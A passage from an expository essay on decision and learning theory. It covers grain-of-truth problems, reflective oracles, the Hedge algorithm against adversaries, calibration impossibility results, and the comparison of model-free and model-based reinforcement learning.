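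Searching for the best action takes AIXI outside its own hypothesis class. Its forecasts alone would not, because the mixture ξ belongs to the class. An agent with limited resources has a similar problem. If each of its hypotheses may use only a certain amount of computing time, comparing them all will generally take longer than that, so its class will generally exclude an opponent that reasons the way it does.

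In the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, readers disagreed about what the designer of a real agent can learn from an uncomputable ideal. One pointed out that searching every possible chess game is impossible, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and then applies a simple evaluation of the position plays well. Another replied that many procedures approach the same ideal when given unlimited resources, and some of them work badly when cut short. The ideal therefore can't explain why a particular procedure works. An ideal can suggest a good design, as in chess, but the designer still needs separate evidence that the shortened version works.

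### Players who predict each other

Game theorists studied the problem of an opponent missing from a player's hypotheses before AI researchers did. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth and acts optimally on its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy. The difficulty is finding a class of policies that contains the best responses of players who use that same class as their hypotheses.

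*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The class also includes a policy with no set round, which defects only after the opponent has. A player who expects the opponent to follow one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

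The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that predicting an opponent can conflict with playing optimally against it. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose neither player randomises, each learns to predict the other's next move, and each plays the best response. Both would then win every round, which is impossible, so at least one must predict badly or respond badly.

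Randomising avoids this contradiction, but a Bayesian that expects to do even slightly better with heads will always show heads. If it expects to do equally well with either side, it has no reason to choose heads and tails in the proportions that equilibrium requires. Leike and colleagues cite Nachbar's work among several impossibility results, which prove that a class with a grain of truth cannot have certain combinations of properties.

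### Reflective oracles

The solution by Leike and colleagues gives every agent access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that program also uses the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

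This last rule avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows the random answer. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that there is an oracle that answers every such question consistently.

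Leike and colleagues take the class of all environments that a program with access to one such oracle can generate. The Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class. To choose between actions a and b, with values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

The agent then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If b is better, the oracle answers no. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The agent therefore needs nothing beyond the oracle to choose the best action, so the class contains the Bayesian agents that use the oracle.

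With this class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players who know which game they are playing and that the others are Bayesians. If they don't know the game, dogmatic priors can still mislead them. In one example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each fears a permanent punishment for changing its policy. Thompson samplers do converge to an approximate equilibrium in any unknown computable game, although they may not learn how to respond in situations that never arise.

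The oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate its answers with increasing accuracy, though the user generally can't tell when an answer is accurate enough. The construction also requires all the agents to share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and their answers may differ when the rules allow a random answer, so the result does not cover agents that use different oracles.

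Two later papers extend the approach. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) allows more than two possible actions and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues replace environments with "universes" that contain the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its choices can be evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

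Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth in a class that includes every computable universe. They prove that the agents converge to behaviour in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This is weaker than a best response to the actual universe, because an agent may still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes.

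### A device that no program can imitate

A class with a reflective oracle is still incomplete. Suppose an agent finds a box that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can do this, and Leike and colleagues prove that a program with a reflective oracle cannot either. The computer engineer Wei Dai started an online debate about whether Solomonoff induction could still learn to use an uncomputable device.

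The bound on log loss gives some reason for optimism about prediction, because it doesn't require a true hypothesis. Suppose the agent sees each of the box's answers twice, first on the box and then in a written copy. One computable hypothesis treats the answers as fair coin flips and predicts every copy with certainty. It loses one bit per answer and nothing on the copies, and Solomonoff induction can lose at most a constant amount more in total. But if other hypotheses help predict the answers, Solomonoff induction could lose less on the answers and more on the copies while staying within the bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that it learns to predict the copies.

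AIXI may also fail to learn that acting on the box's answers is worthwhile. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 a round by ignoring the box, or 1 by consulting it and repeating its answer. An agent that believed the answers were coin flips and that repeating them earns 1 would choose the best policy, despite being wrong about the answers. If AIXI consulted the box often enough, this hypothesis would predict the rewards well and gain weight. But if, under AIXI's prior, the box is expected to be worth less than 0.6, even counting the value of what AIXI might learn, AIXI will ignore the box and never see that evidence, while its log loss stays within the bound.

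The argument for prediction does not apply to action, because an agent that sees only the rewards of its own policy can't evaluate other policies. Hutter's theorem overcomes this problem for some classes of environments, but if the true environment is missing from the class, its prior w is zero, so the bound Δ/w does not limit the loss.

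## Which behaviours can a Bayesian learner fail to acquire, and what would prove it?

Demski suggested in *Bayesianism?* that a proof might settle his question by showing whether Bayesian systems can learn behaviours that other systems learn. Each failure described so far occurs in an agent with a particular hypothesis class. A proof about Bayesian systems in general would have to cover every prior, and almost any sensible policy is optimal under some prior.

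### Why "no Bayesian can learn this" is usually false

The statistician Abraham Wald compared policies without using a prior, by working out the average utility each policy earns in each possible world. One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high in every world and higher in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it, and an agent has no good reason to use an inadmissible one.

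Wald's complete class theorem is simplest with finitely many worlds, where every admissible policy maximises expected utility under some prior over those worlds. Demski explains the proof in *Complete Class*, using an example with two worlds. A safe action is worth 2 in both. One risky action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and another is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, yet no prior recommends the safe one, because at least one risky action always has an expected value of 5.5 or more. The theorem still holds because policies may randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky actions has an expected value of 5.5 in both worlds, so it dominates the safe action.

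To prove this, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value in the first world on one axis and its value in the second on the other. Mixing two policies can give any point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex region. If a policy is admissible, no point in the region improves on it, so a straight line through its point separates the region from all the points that would. In the example, this is the line on which the two values add up to 11. The slope of the line gives a weight for each world, here one half each. With those weights as the prior, no policy has a higher expected value than the admissible one.

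Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a version that needs only "some weak conditions". For any policy that is not optimal under any prior, there is another that is optimal under some prior and does at least as well in every world. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that with infinitely many worlds, an admissible policy may be optimal under no prior, though under certain regularity conditions it is still a limit of policies that are. They restore the connection between admissibility and optimality under a prior, without those conditions, by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities.

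The theorem also applies to learners. A learner that faces a fixed number of rounds, with finitely many actions and observations, could be in only finitely many deterministic worlds. So any learner that no other policy dominates, even a model-free one, does exactly what some Bayesian could do. The dogmatic priors described earlier can make even a poor policy optimal.

But the proof starts from a policy and finds a prior for it, whereas a designer has to choose the prior before knowing which policy will turn out well. Demski notes that the theorem supports only "some" prior. A useful claim that a Bayesian can't learn something must therefore specify the hypothesis class.

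### An opponent who knows the agent's rule

Suppose an agent plays matching pennies as the player who wins when the sides match. It believes the opponent's moves are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and it starts with a uniform prior over the bias. Its forecasts follow Laplace's rule, so it shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. The opponent knows this and always shows the opposite side to the agent's.

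In the first round the counts are level, so the agent shows heads and the opponent shows tails. Tails is now ahead, so the agent shows tails, the opponent shows heads, and the counts are level again. This repeats, so the opponent alternates between tails and heads and the agent loses every round. After 10,000 rounds the agent has won none, while always showing heads would have won 5,000. On any sequence of 10,000 moves, always showing the more frequent side wins at least 5,000 rounds.

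The agent's total log loss is about 10,006 bits, nearly as good as the 10,000 bits of the best coin hypothesis, a fair coin. Its forecast for heads is exactly one half in half of the rounds and slightly below one half in the others. But its choice depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so a tiny error can make it lose a round.

If the agent tosses a coin whenever the counts are level, it wins half of those rounds. The counts are level every second round, so it wins about 2,500 rounds in total. With a slightly lopsided prior, the agent would never be indifferent and would lose every round again.

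A machine that alternated between tails and heads would beat the agent just as thoroughly. A Bayesian that gave some probability to alternation would soon win every round against this machine, but an opponent who knew the Bayesian's rule could beat it with a different sequence. If an agent's past observations determine its next move, such an opponent can work out all its moves in advance. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result.

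The gap can be even wider when there are more than two actions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers an opponent who assigns a loss to each of K actions in every round. If the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the action that the agent is about to take and 0 to the rest, the agent loses 1 every round, but repeating the best single action would have lost at most 1/K a round on average. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the agent loses 10,000 when it could have lost 1,000 or less.

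### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge is a method of choosing among K options that does well even against an opponent who knows it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, traces it to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. After each round, the learner sees what every option would have lost, including those it didn't choose. In the next round, it picks each option with a probability proportional to

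e^(−η × the option's total loss so far)

where η is a positive learning rate. In matching pennies the options are heads and tails, and a lost round counts as a loss of 1.

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) sets Hedge's learning rate η to √(8 ln K / T) for a game with K options and T rounds, which is about 0.0235 for two options and 10,000 rounds. If always showing heads would have won one more round so far than always showing tails, Hedge shows heads with a probability of 50.6%. With a lead of 100 rounds, the probability rises to 91%.

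With this learning rate, Hedge's expected losses exceed those of the best fixed option by at most √(T ln K / 2), or about 59 rounds. The best fixed option wins at least 5,000 rounds, so Hedge wins at least about 4,940 on average. This holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and every earlier move, as long as it can't see the result of the current random choice. With 99% probability, Hedge wins at least about 4,790 rounds.

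The proof resembles the one for log loss. Let W be the sum of the weights e^(−η × total loss) over all the options. At the start, W is equal to K. If the best option loses L* rounds in total, W ends up no smaller than that option's own weight, e^(−ηL*), because no weight is negative. In a round that Hedge loses with probability q, W shrinks by a factor of at least e^(ηq − η²/8). If Hedge expects to lose L rounds in total, then

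e^(−ηL*) ≤ K × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

With the chosen η, the two terms on the right are each about 29.4 rounds, for a total of about 59. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(T ln K). Hedge with a gradually falling learning rate achieves the same growth without knowing T in advance.

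Winning 4,940 rounds is slightly worse than tossing a fair coin every time, which wins 5,000 on average. But if the opponent shows heads in 6,000 rounds, coin tossing still wins only 5,000 on average, while Hedge wins at least about 5,940. Hedge does worse than the Bayesian when the Bayesian's assumption is true. Against a real coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Hedge wins about 30 fewer rounds than always showing heads would, while the Bayesian wins only two or three fewer.

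Hedge can also choose among whole policies. Suppose the delivery robot learns every evening how both routes did, and uses Hedge to choose among the eight policies that repeat every three days. In 1,000 days, the best of these policies delivers about 833 parcels on time, so Hedge delivers at least about 800 on average. Always taking the bridge delivers only 667. The robot needs no hypothesis about ships to do this, but the right timetable has to be among its eight policies.

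### What randomising adds

Hedge uses the same weights as the Gibbs posteriors described earlier, but the weights alone would not protect the agent. If the agent always showed the side with the greater weight, it would lose every round, as the Bayesian does. Choosing at random protects it because the opponent can then know the probabilities but can't know the move in advance.

An agent with only coin hypotheses has no reason to randomise. If it forecasts heads with probability p, showing heads is worth p, showing tails is worth 1 − p, and any mixture is worth something in between. Under all its hypotheses, the opponent's moves are independent of the agent's, so the agent expects to gain nothing by hiding its move.

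A different hypothesis class can give the agent a reason to randomise. Suppose the agent has a third action, tossing a coin and showing the result, and treats the success rates of the three actions as unrelated. Against this opponent, heads and tails fail every time and the toss wins half the time. The agent soon settles on the toss and wins almost 5,000 rounds just by maximising expected utility.

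Hedge is optimal under some prior, as we would expect from the complete class theorem. An agent that gives the same probability to every possible sequence of 10,000 moves by the opponent expects to win 5,000 rounds whatever it does. Hedge is therefore optimal for this agent, but so is always showing heads, and so is the rule that lost every round. Under this prior, maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer Hedge.

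### No prior is calibrated on every sequence

Statisticians discovered a similar problem with weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. To measure the calibration error, we group the days by forecast, multiply the gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain in each group by the number of days in that group, and add up the results.

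*U-Calibration* (2023) proves that if an agent acts on forecasts and its utility stays within a fixed range, its regret compared with the best fixed action is at most four times the forecasts' calibration error. If this error grows more slowly than the number of days, the average regret goes to zero for every such agent, whatever its goal.

In matching pennies, the Bayesian's calibration error is about 5,000, even though its average forecast is nearly equal to the frequency of heads. The opponent showed tails in all 5,000 rounds where the forecast was exactly one half, and heads in every round where it was slightly lower. A low log loss doesn't rule out such an error. Log loss is one of many proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that a forecaster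 has to do well under all of these rules to guarantee low regret for every agent. The Bayesian's penalty exceeds that of the best coin hypothesis by 6 bits under log loss, but by 5,000 if the penalty is the number of lost rounds.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain of being calibrated in the long run, including on any selection of days chosen using only information available beforehand. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. Even if the maximum has been above it on 80% of a very large number of days, the forecaster must remain certain that the two outcomes will balance in future. Dawid found this hard to accept, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and know it. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some prior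 could be calibrated on every sequence and so deserve this confidence.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior can guarantee calibrated forecasts in every environment. For any prior, he described weather that depends on the forecasts, so that the true chance of rain always differs from the stated one. When the forecast is 0.3, for example, the true chance is 0.8. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, use a simpler rule: it rains whenever the forecast is below one half and stays dry otherwise. They trace this argument back at least to Putnam in 1963. The opponent in matching pennies likewise chooses the side that the learner considers less likely.

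*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that every Bayesian forecaster fails on typical sequences, not just on rare exceptions. But "typical" is meant in a topological sense, in which a typical sequence of coin flips has no stable frequency of heads. The paper also accepts that a pragmatic statistician need not worry, and cites Schervish's view that calibration has little to do with practical questions.

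Randomising removes the obstacle here too. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can make forecasts match observed frequencies arbitrarily closely on any sequence. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing a 0.49 and a 0.51 chance of rain, and the weather can't depend on the toss. If it rains on half of the days, it will rain on about half of the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If it rains more often, the forecaster can move to higher numbers.

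Vovk and Shafer later strengthened this result by proving that a randomising forecaster can pass any given set of statistical tests, not only tests of calibration. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved that the average error of such forecasters can't in general shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Foster and Vohra also showed that when players in a game respond to calibrated forecasts of one another, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from the moves that a shared signal recommends.

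### Is the prior to blame?

A Bayesian can reply, as Joseph Kadane did in a comment printed with Dawid's article, that these agents just had bad priors. Beliefs can be coherent (consistent with one another) without fitting the world. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon turn out to be wrong. Kadane accepted that nobody can state a complete prior, which would have to allow even for new meteorological theories. But a forecaster who had stated one would have no reason to change anything after discovering a run of bad forecasts.

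This reply is convincing when the opponent alternates, because the agent left out an obvious hypothesis. The complete class theorem also supports it when there are finitely many possible environments, all fixed in advance. The reply is weaker when the environment responds to the forecasts, because Oakes's construction works against every prior. The reply also doesn't help a designer find a good prior.

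Dawid concluded that forecasters should repair or replace their own priors when they are clearly failing, as they would a statistical package. He acknowledged that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards and not guaranteed to work any better. Sixteen years later, Foster and Vohra proved calibration for a method that is not derived from any prior.

### The form of a decisive theorem

A theorem of the kind Demski proposed therefore needs to specify several things. It has to name the Bayesian's hypothesis class, together with its prior and its rule for breaking ties. It also needs a set of environments, a competitor with the same observations, computing power and access to randomness, and a standard of success, such as the best policy in a stated set. A proof that the Bayesian fails to learn would then establish that

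1. in every environment in the set, the competitor's average regret goes to zero, and
2. in at least one of them, the Bayesian's average regret stays above some positive number.

The competitor has to succeed in every environment in the set, because otherwise a policy could win the comparison without learning anything. "Always take the bridge", for example, does better than most learners wherever the bridge is the better route. A theorem in the Bayesian learner's favour would have to show that the learner's average regret also goes to zero in every environment in the set.

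Several of the earlier examples come close to this form or meet it:

| Example | Bayesian's class | Competitor | Standard | Lasting loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms that succeed 40% and 20% of the time | Success rates that add up to 1 | A separate average for each arm, with regular trials | Better arm | 0.05 |
| Disaster bet | H1 and H2 | An average of what the bet would have paid | Better of betting and declining | 1.01 |
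| Grünwald and Langford's classifiers | An infinite list of classifiers, each with a fixed error rate | A rule that scores the same classifiers by their errors | Best classifier on the list | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Coins of any bias | Hedge | Better of heads and tails | 0.5 |

A slightly larger class of hypotheses would remove most or all of the loss in the two arms and the disaster bet. In the disaster bet, for example, the agent could consider every possible forecast of the three outcomes. These examples therefore prove only that particular classes are bad, a much weaker claim than the one Demski had in mind.

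Grünwald and Langford's result is stronger in one respect, because the competitor uses the same classifiers, prior and data as the Bayesian. But in practice neither learner could search a list long enough to contain the lucky classifiers, so their computing power is equal only because both are assumed to have an unlimited amount.

Matching pennies is the most general of these examples, because an opponent that can work out a Bayesian's moves can defeat it whatever its hypothesis class. Such an opponent can also defeat any other learner that doesn't randomise. The model-free learner that succeeded with the two arms would lose every round, because its schedule of trials is fixed. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* makes the same point about UCB, a standard deterministic method for choosing among arms, which does well with random rewards but can do badly against an adversary.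 The example therefore shows a weakness of predictable agents in general, which a Bayesian with the coin-tossing action and a suitable class can avoid, as Hedge does.

Other results lack one of the required parts. Oakes's theorem covers every prior, and Foster and Vohra's forecaster is a suitable competitor, but both results use calibration as the standard, and an agent with badly calibrated forecasts can still act well. The delivery robot comes to expect the bridge to be on time 90% of the time when the true figure is 67%, yet it takes the better of the two routes. Dogmatic priors can mislead an agent even when its class contains the truth, so the resulting failures aren't evidence about missing hypotheses. Nachbar's result doesn't involve a competitor that does better. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies favours the Bayesian, but it requires the true environment to be in the class.

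None of these results compares a Bayesian that has a broad class of hypotheses, such as every environment a program can simulate within a fixed time, with a competitor limited to the same amount of computation. Such a class might well include hypotheses under which the competitor's behaviour is optimal. A proof that the Bayesian can't learn this behaviour would have to show that it never comes to believe those hypotheses, or that it can't work out what to do if it does.

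## Does learning behaviour directly, without a world model, avoid the problem?

Model-free learning, the alternative that Demski named in *Bayesianism?*, looks attractive when all of an agent's hypotheses are false, because it learns from rewards without modelling the world. In the disaster bet, a learner that tracked the bet's average payoff would have stopped betting, while the Bayesian kept losing.

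In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a later essay, Demski describes model-free learning as a way to reduce modelling assumptions to zero. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recount a similar argument in *General agents contain world models*. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by responding to it without representing it. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) add a practical reason in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* Most guarantees for learning from rewards assume that the learner can represent the environment or its values exactly. This is rarely true in practice, and even a small error can make the guarantees fail.

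### A service station with a reputation

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives an example where the model-free learner does better. A service station handles one customer at a time, and each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes the job in each time step with probability 1/2. Fast service costs $0.50 a step and always finishes in one step. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. The best policy is to always use fast service, which earns $0.50 a step.

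Two simple agents start with slow service and stick with it. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes that it will stay the same, so it never accounts for the customers its slow service keeps away. The other also tries a little fast service to see whether profits rise, but they don't, presumably because a few fast jobs hardly change the longest of the last twelve waits.

The third agent uses Q-learning, a standard model-free method. For each state s and action a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward, with later rewards discounted. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

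reward just received + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. It also gives actions a bonus when it has rarely tried them. The only thing this agent records about its situation is whether a customer is present. It has no concept of reputation, but in simulations it eventually learns that fast service pays.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou prove that their agent reaches some level of competence in any environment. The time this takes depends on how many states the agent distinguishes and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on the environment's complexity. In the long run, the agent's loss per step is at most a constant times the "distortion", which measures how badly its states predict the value of acting optimally.

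### Model-free learners also leave things out

A Q-learner has no hypotheses about ships, but it can still lack the right states. Suppose ships close the bridge every third day, and the delivery robot keeps separate Q-values for each day of a three-day cycle. It will learn to take the bridge, the bridge and then the road, which is the best policy. Now suppose it keeps Q-values for each day of the week instead. Ships come equally often on all seven days, so the robot estimates that the bridge is worth two thirds of a parcel every day. It always takes the bridge and loses half a parcel every three days compared with the best policy. More data will not help, just as it did not help the Bayesian robot with no hypothesis about ships.

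The guarantee also depends on how the learner measures success. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou define the averaging time of a policy as the smallest τ for which

| average reward over T steps − long-run average | ≤ τ / T

for every T and after every possible history. A policy with a finite τ earns the same long-run average whatever the agent did before it started following the policy. In the choice between two doors, where the wrong one leads to a reward of 0 forever, no policy has a finite averaging time. The comparison therefore excludes policies whose success depends on never having made a fatal mistake. Model-free learning does not solve the problem of traps any more than Thompson sampling does.

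### What it costs to learn from rewards alone

Suppose the ships follow a twenty-day timetable, and the robot considers every policy that repeats every twenty days. With two routes, there are 2²⁰ of these policies, or 1,048,576. The robot could judge them all by choosing a route at random every morning, then scoring each policy on the cycles where the robot's choices matched it. But all twenty choices will match any given policy only about once in a million cycles, or once every 57,000 years.

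Jia and colleagues describe this method, known as importance sampling. After n episodes, the estimated value of a policy is

(Aᴴ / n) × total reward from the episodes that match it

where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. The estimate is correct on average but extremely noisy. To find a policy within ε of the best, the learner needs about Aᴴ × ln(number of policies) / ε² episodes, with the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the robot and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.5 billion, ignoring a constant factor.

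The learner could instead try each policy separately, which takes few episodes when there are few policies. If it can recognise every state, it could also learn about each state and action separately. A "no free lunch" theorem implies that for some sets of policies, every method needs at least about M/ε² episodes, where M is the smallest of Aᴴ, the number of policies, and the number of state-action pairs.

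Some sets of policies are much easier. Jia and colleagues measure the difficulty by a set's spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can collectively reach at a single step in any environment without randomness. If each policy takes the bridge in just one state and the road in all others, the spanning capacity over twenty steps is 21, however many states there are. With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to this capacity.

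But a learner that can only act in the real environment may need far more data. Jia and colleagues prove this with environments built from combination locks. In a simple lock, only one sequence of twenty choices between two actions earns a reward. At each step, the learner is either still on the right path or has left it. If it can recognise these two states, it can try both actions in each of them within 80 episodes and work out the combination. If every state looks new each time, it has to guess whole sequences, which takes about half a million episodes on average.

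Later work shows that better access to the environment doesn't fully solve this problem. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a deterministic learner may need a number of samples exponential in the number of steps, even with a full simulator and a set of policies that contains the optimal one. They conclude that methods that learn only policies "cannot explore". They also prove that if the set lacks the optimal policy, learners may need exponentially many samples even when they can restart from a well-chosen range of states. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nobody yet knows whether such restarts would suffice if the set included the optimal policy.

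Efficient methods exist under stronger assumptions. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for three algorithms that need not have the optimal policy in their set. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its policies, and small improvements must lead towards the best policy in the set without getting stuck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite an efficient method for a learner that starts with a set of possible value functions and has a simulator that can return to previously seen states. But that set must contain the correct value function, which is the grain of truth assumption applied to values instead of environments.

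### Is the world simpler than the best policy?

Learning without a world model does not always require more data. When a learner can list every state, the best guarantees for model-based and model-free methods differ by only a modest factor, as Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) note in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When there are too many states to list, the learner has to compress what it knows, so it matters whether the environment or the best policy is simpler to describe.

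Dong, Luo and Ma construct a case where the environment is much simpler. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit after the point disappears and the others move one place left. One action does nothing else. The other has a small penalty and also adds 2⁻²⁰, which flips the twentieth digit of the new state if we ignore carrying. The reward is roughly equal to the first digit, so the agent should make every new twentieth digit a 1, which increases the reward nineteen steps later.

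For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The optimal policy depends on the twenty-first binary digit of the current state. That digit alternates as the state increases from 0 to 1, which divides the policy into 2²¹ pieces, or about two million. Even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward must have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the horizon. To represent such a policy, a neural network with a fixed number of layers would need a width that also grows exponentially. An agent that knows the simple dynamics can find good actions by planning ahead.

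This comparison depends on how the agent represents its policy, because a short computer program could read the twenty-first digit. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) prove a similar gap for a broad class of environments, where small circuits of fixed depth can represent the dynamics and rewards, but fixed-depth circuits for the optimal Q-values must be exponentially large. Young (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that a learned world model can also generalise better than learned values, provided the designer knows something about the world's structure.

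It is also easy to construct environments where a good policy is simpler than the dynamics. Dong, Luo and Ma point out that part of the environment may be arbitrarily hard to predict but have no effect on the reward. A robot that crosses a crowded bridge doesn't need to predict the faces it will see. "Bridge, bridge, road" is a very short policy, though a full explanation of why the ships come every third day could be very long. Dong, Luo and Ma suspect that many real problems have simpler dynamics than policies, and they found such cases fairly often among randomly generated environments. But the state of each of those environments was a single number, so the result is weak evidence about the real world.

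### Do capable agents contain a model anyway?

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent must learn a world model to become general, even if nobody builds one into it. They study an agent that is given goals with up to n parts, which it must complete in order. Some goals let the agent choose between two such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

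The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, suppose the bridge is on time with probability 0.9 each day, independently of other days. We ask a robot to achieve either more than k on-time crossings out of 100 or at most k, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. If it is good at such goals, it will choose "more than k" when k is 89 and "at most k" when k is 90. From this switch, we can infer that the bridge is on time on about 90% of days.

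If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after an action, the recovered estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.9, n = 101 and the agent succeeds as often as possible, the error is at most 0.042. If it succeeds only half as often, the limit rises to 0.06. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as they mastered longer goals.

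The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the full current state, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must not randomise, and it must be able to get from any state to any other, which again rules out traps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, randomise, or can achieve fewer goals, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

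The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent represents that model explicitly or uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues add that the Conant–Ashby theorem on good regulators shows much less. Under strong assumptions, it establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and such a policy could take the same action in every state.

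The model need not be complete either. For a disaster with probability 0.01, the error bound with n = 101 is 0.014, so the recovered probability could be zero. The agent could therefore be good at all goals with up to 101 parts without having learned the one probability that matters in the disaster bet. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent good only at goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

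These results matter less for an agent with one fixed goal, because a false hypothesis can be good enough for that goal without being good enough for a wide range of goals. Suppose the bridge has a two-in-three chance of being on time each day, but the robot is certain of Clear. It still delivers as many parcels as it can, because the bridge is still the better route. But if we ask it to choose between making more than 80 punctual crossings out of 100 and making at most 80, it will choose "more than 80" and succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

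### The exchange between Demski and Kosoy

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that even methods called model-free rely on models in a loose sense. Many train in a simulator, which is a model the designer provides. Others divide experience into episodes, such as games of chess, and assume that an action affects rewards only within its own episode. Optimal Direct Policy Search tries more and more programs as policies, running each for longer and longer, while spending a growing share of its time on the best one so far. It works only if the environment keeps returning to the same states.

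Policy gradient methods make all the actions before a reward more likely, in proportion to the reward. Bad actions taken before a reward also become more likely, but these errors cancel out if similar situations recur often enough. Demski was unsure exactly what these methods assume, but he thought they might not converge in real life before the heat death of the universe. Actor-critic methods learn faster because one part, the critic, predicts total future reward, and the other part favours actions that raise this prediction. Demski pointed out that the critic still makes predictions, though only of a single quantity.

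Demski conjectures that learning to act is harder than learning to forecast because feedback on actions is less informative. An agent can see afterwards which forecast would have been better, but it doesn't see what other actions would have earned, so it has to predict this. He mentions evolution as a counterexample, because reproductive success selects behaviour directly. But an individual can't learn this way during its life, since evolution works through the deaths of individuals.

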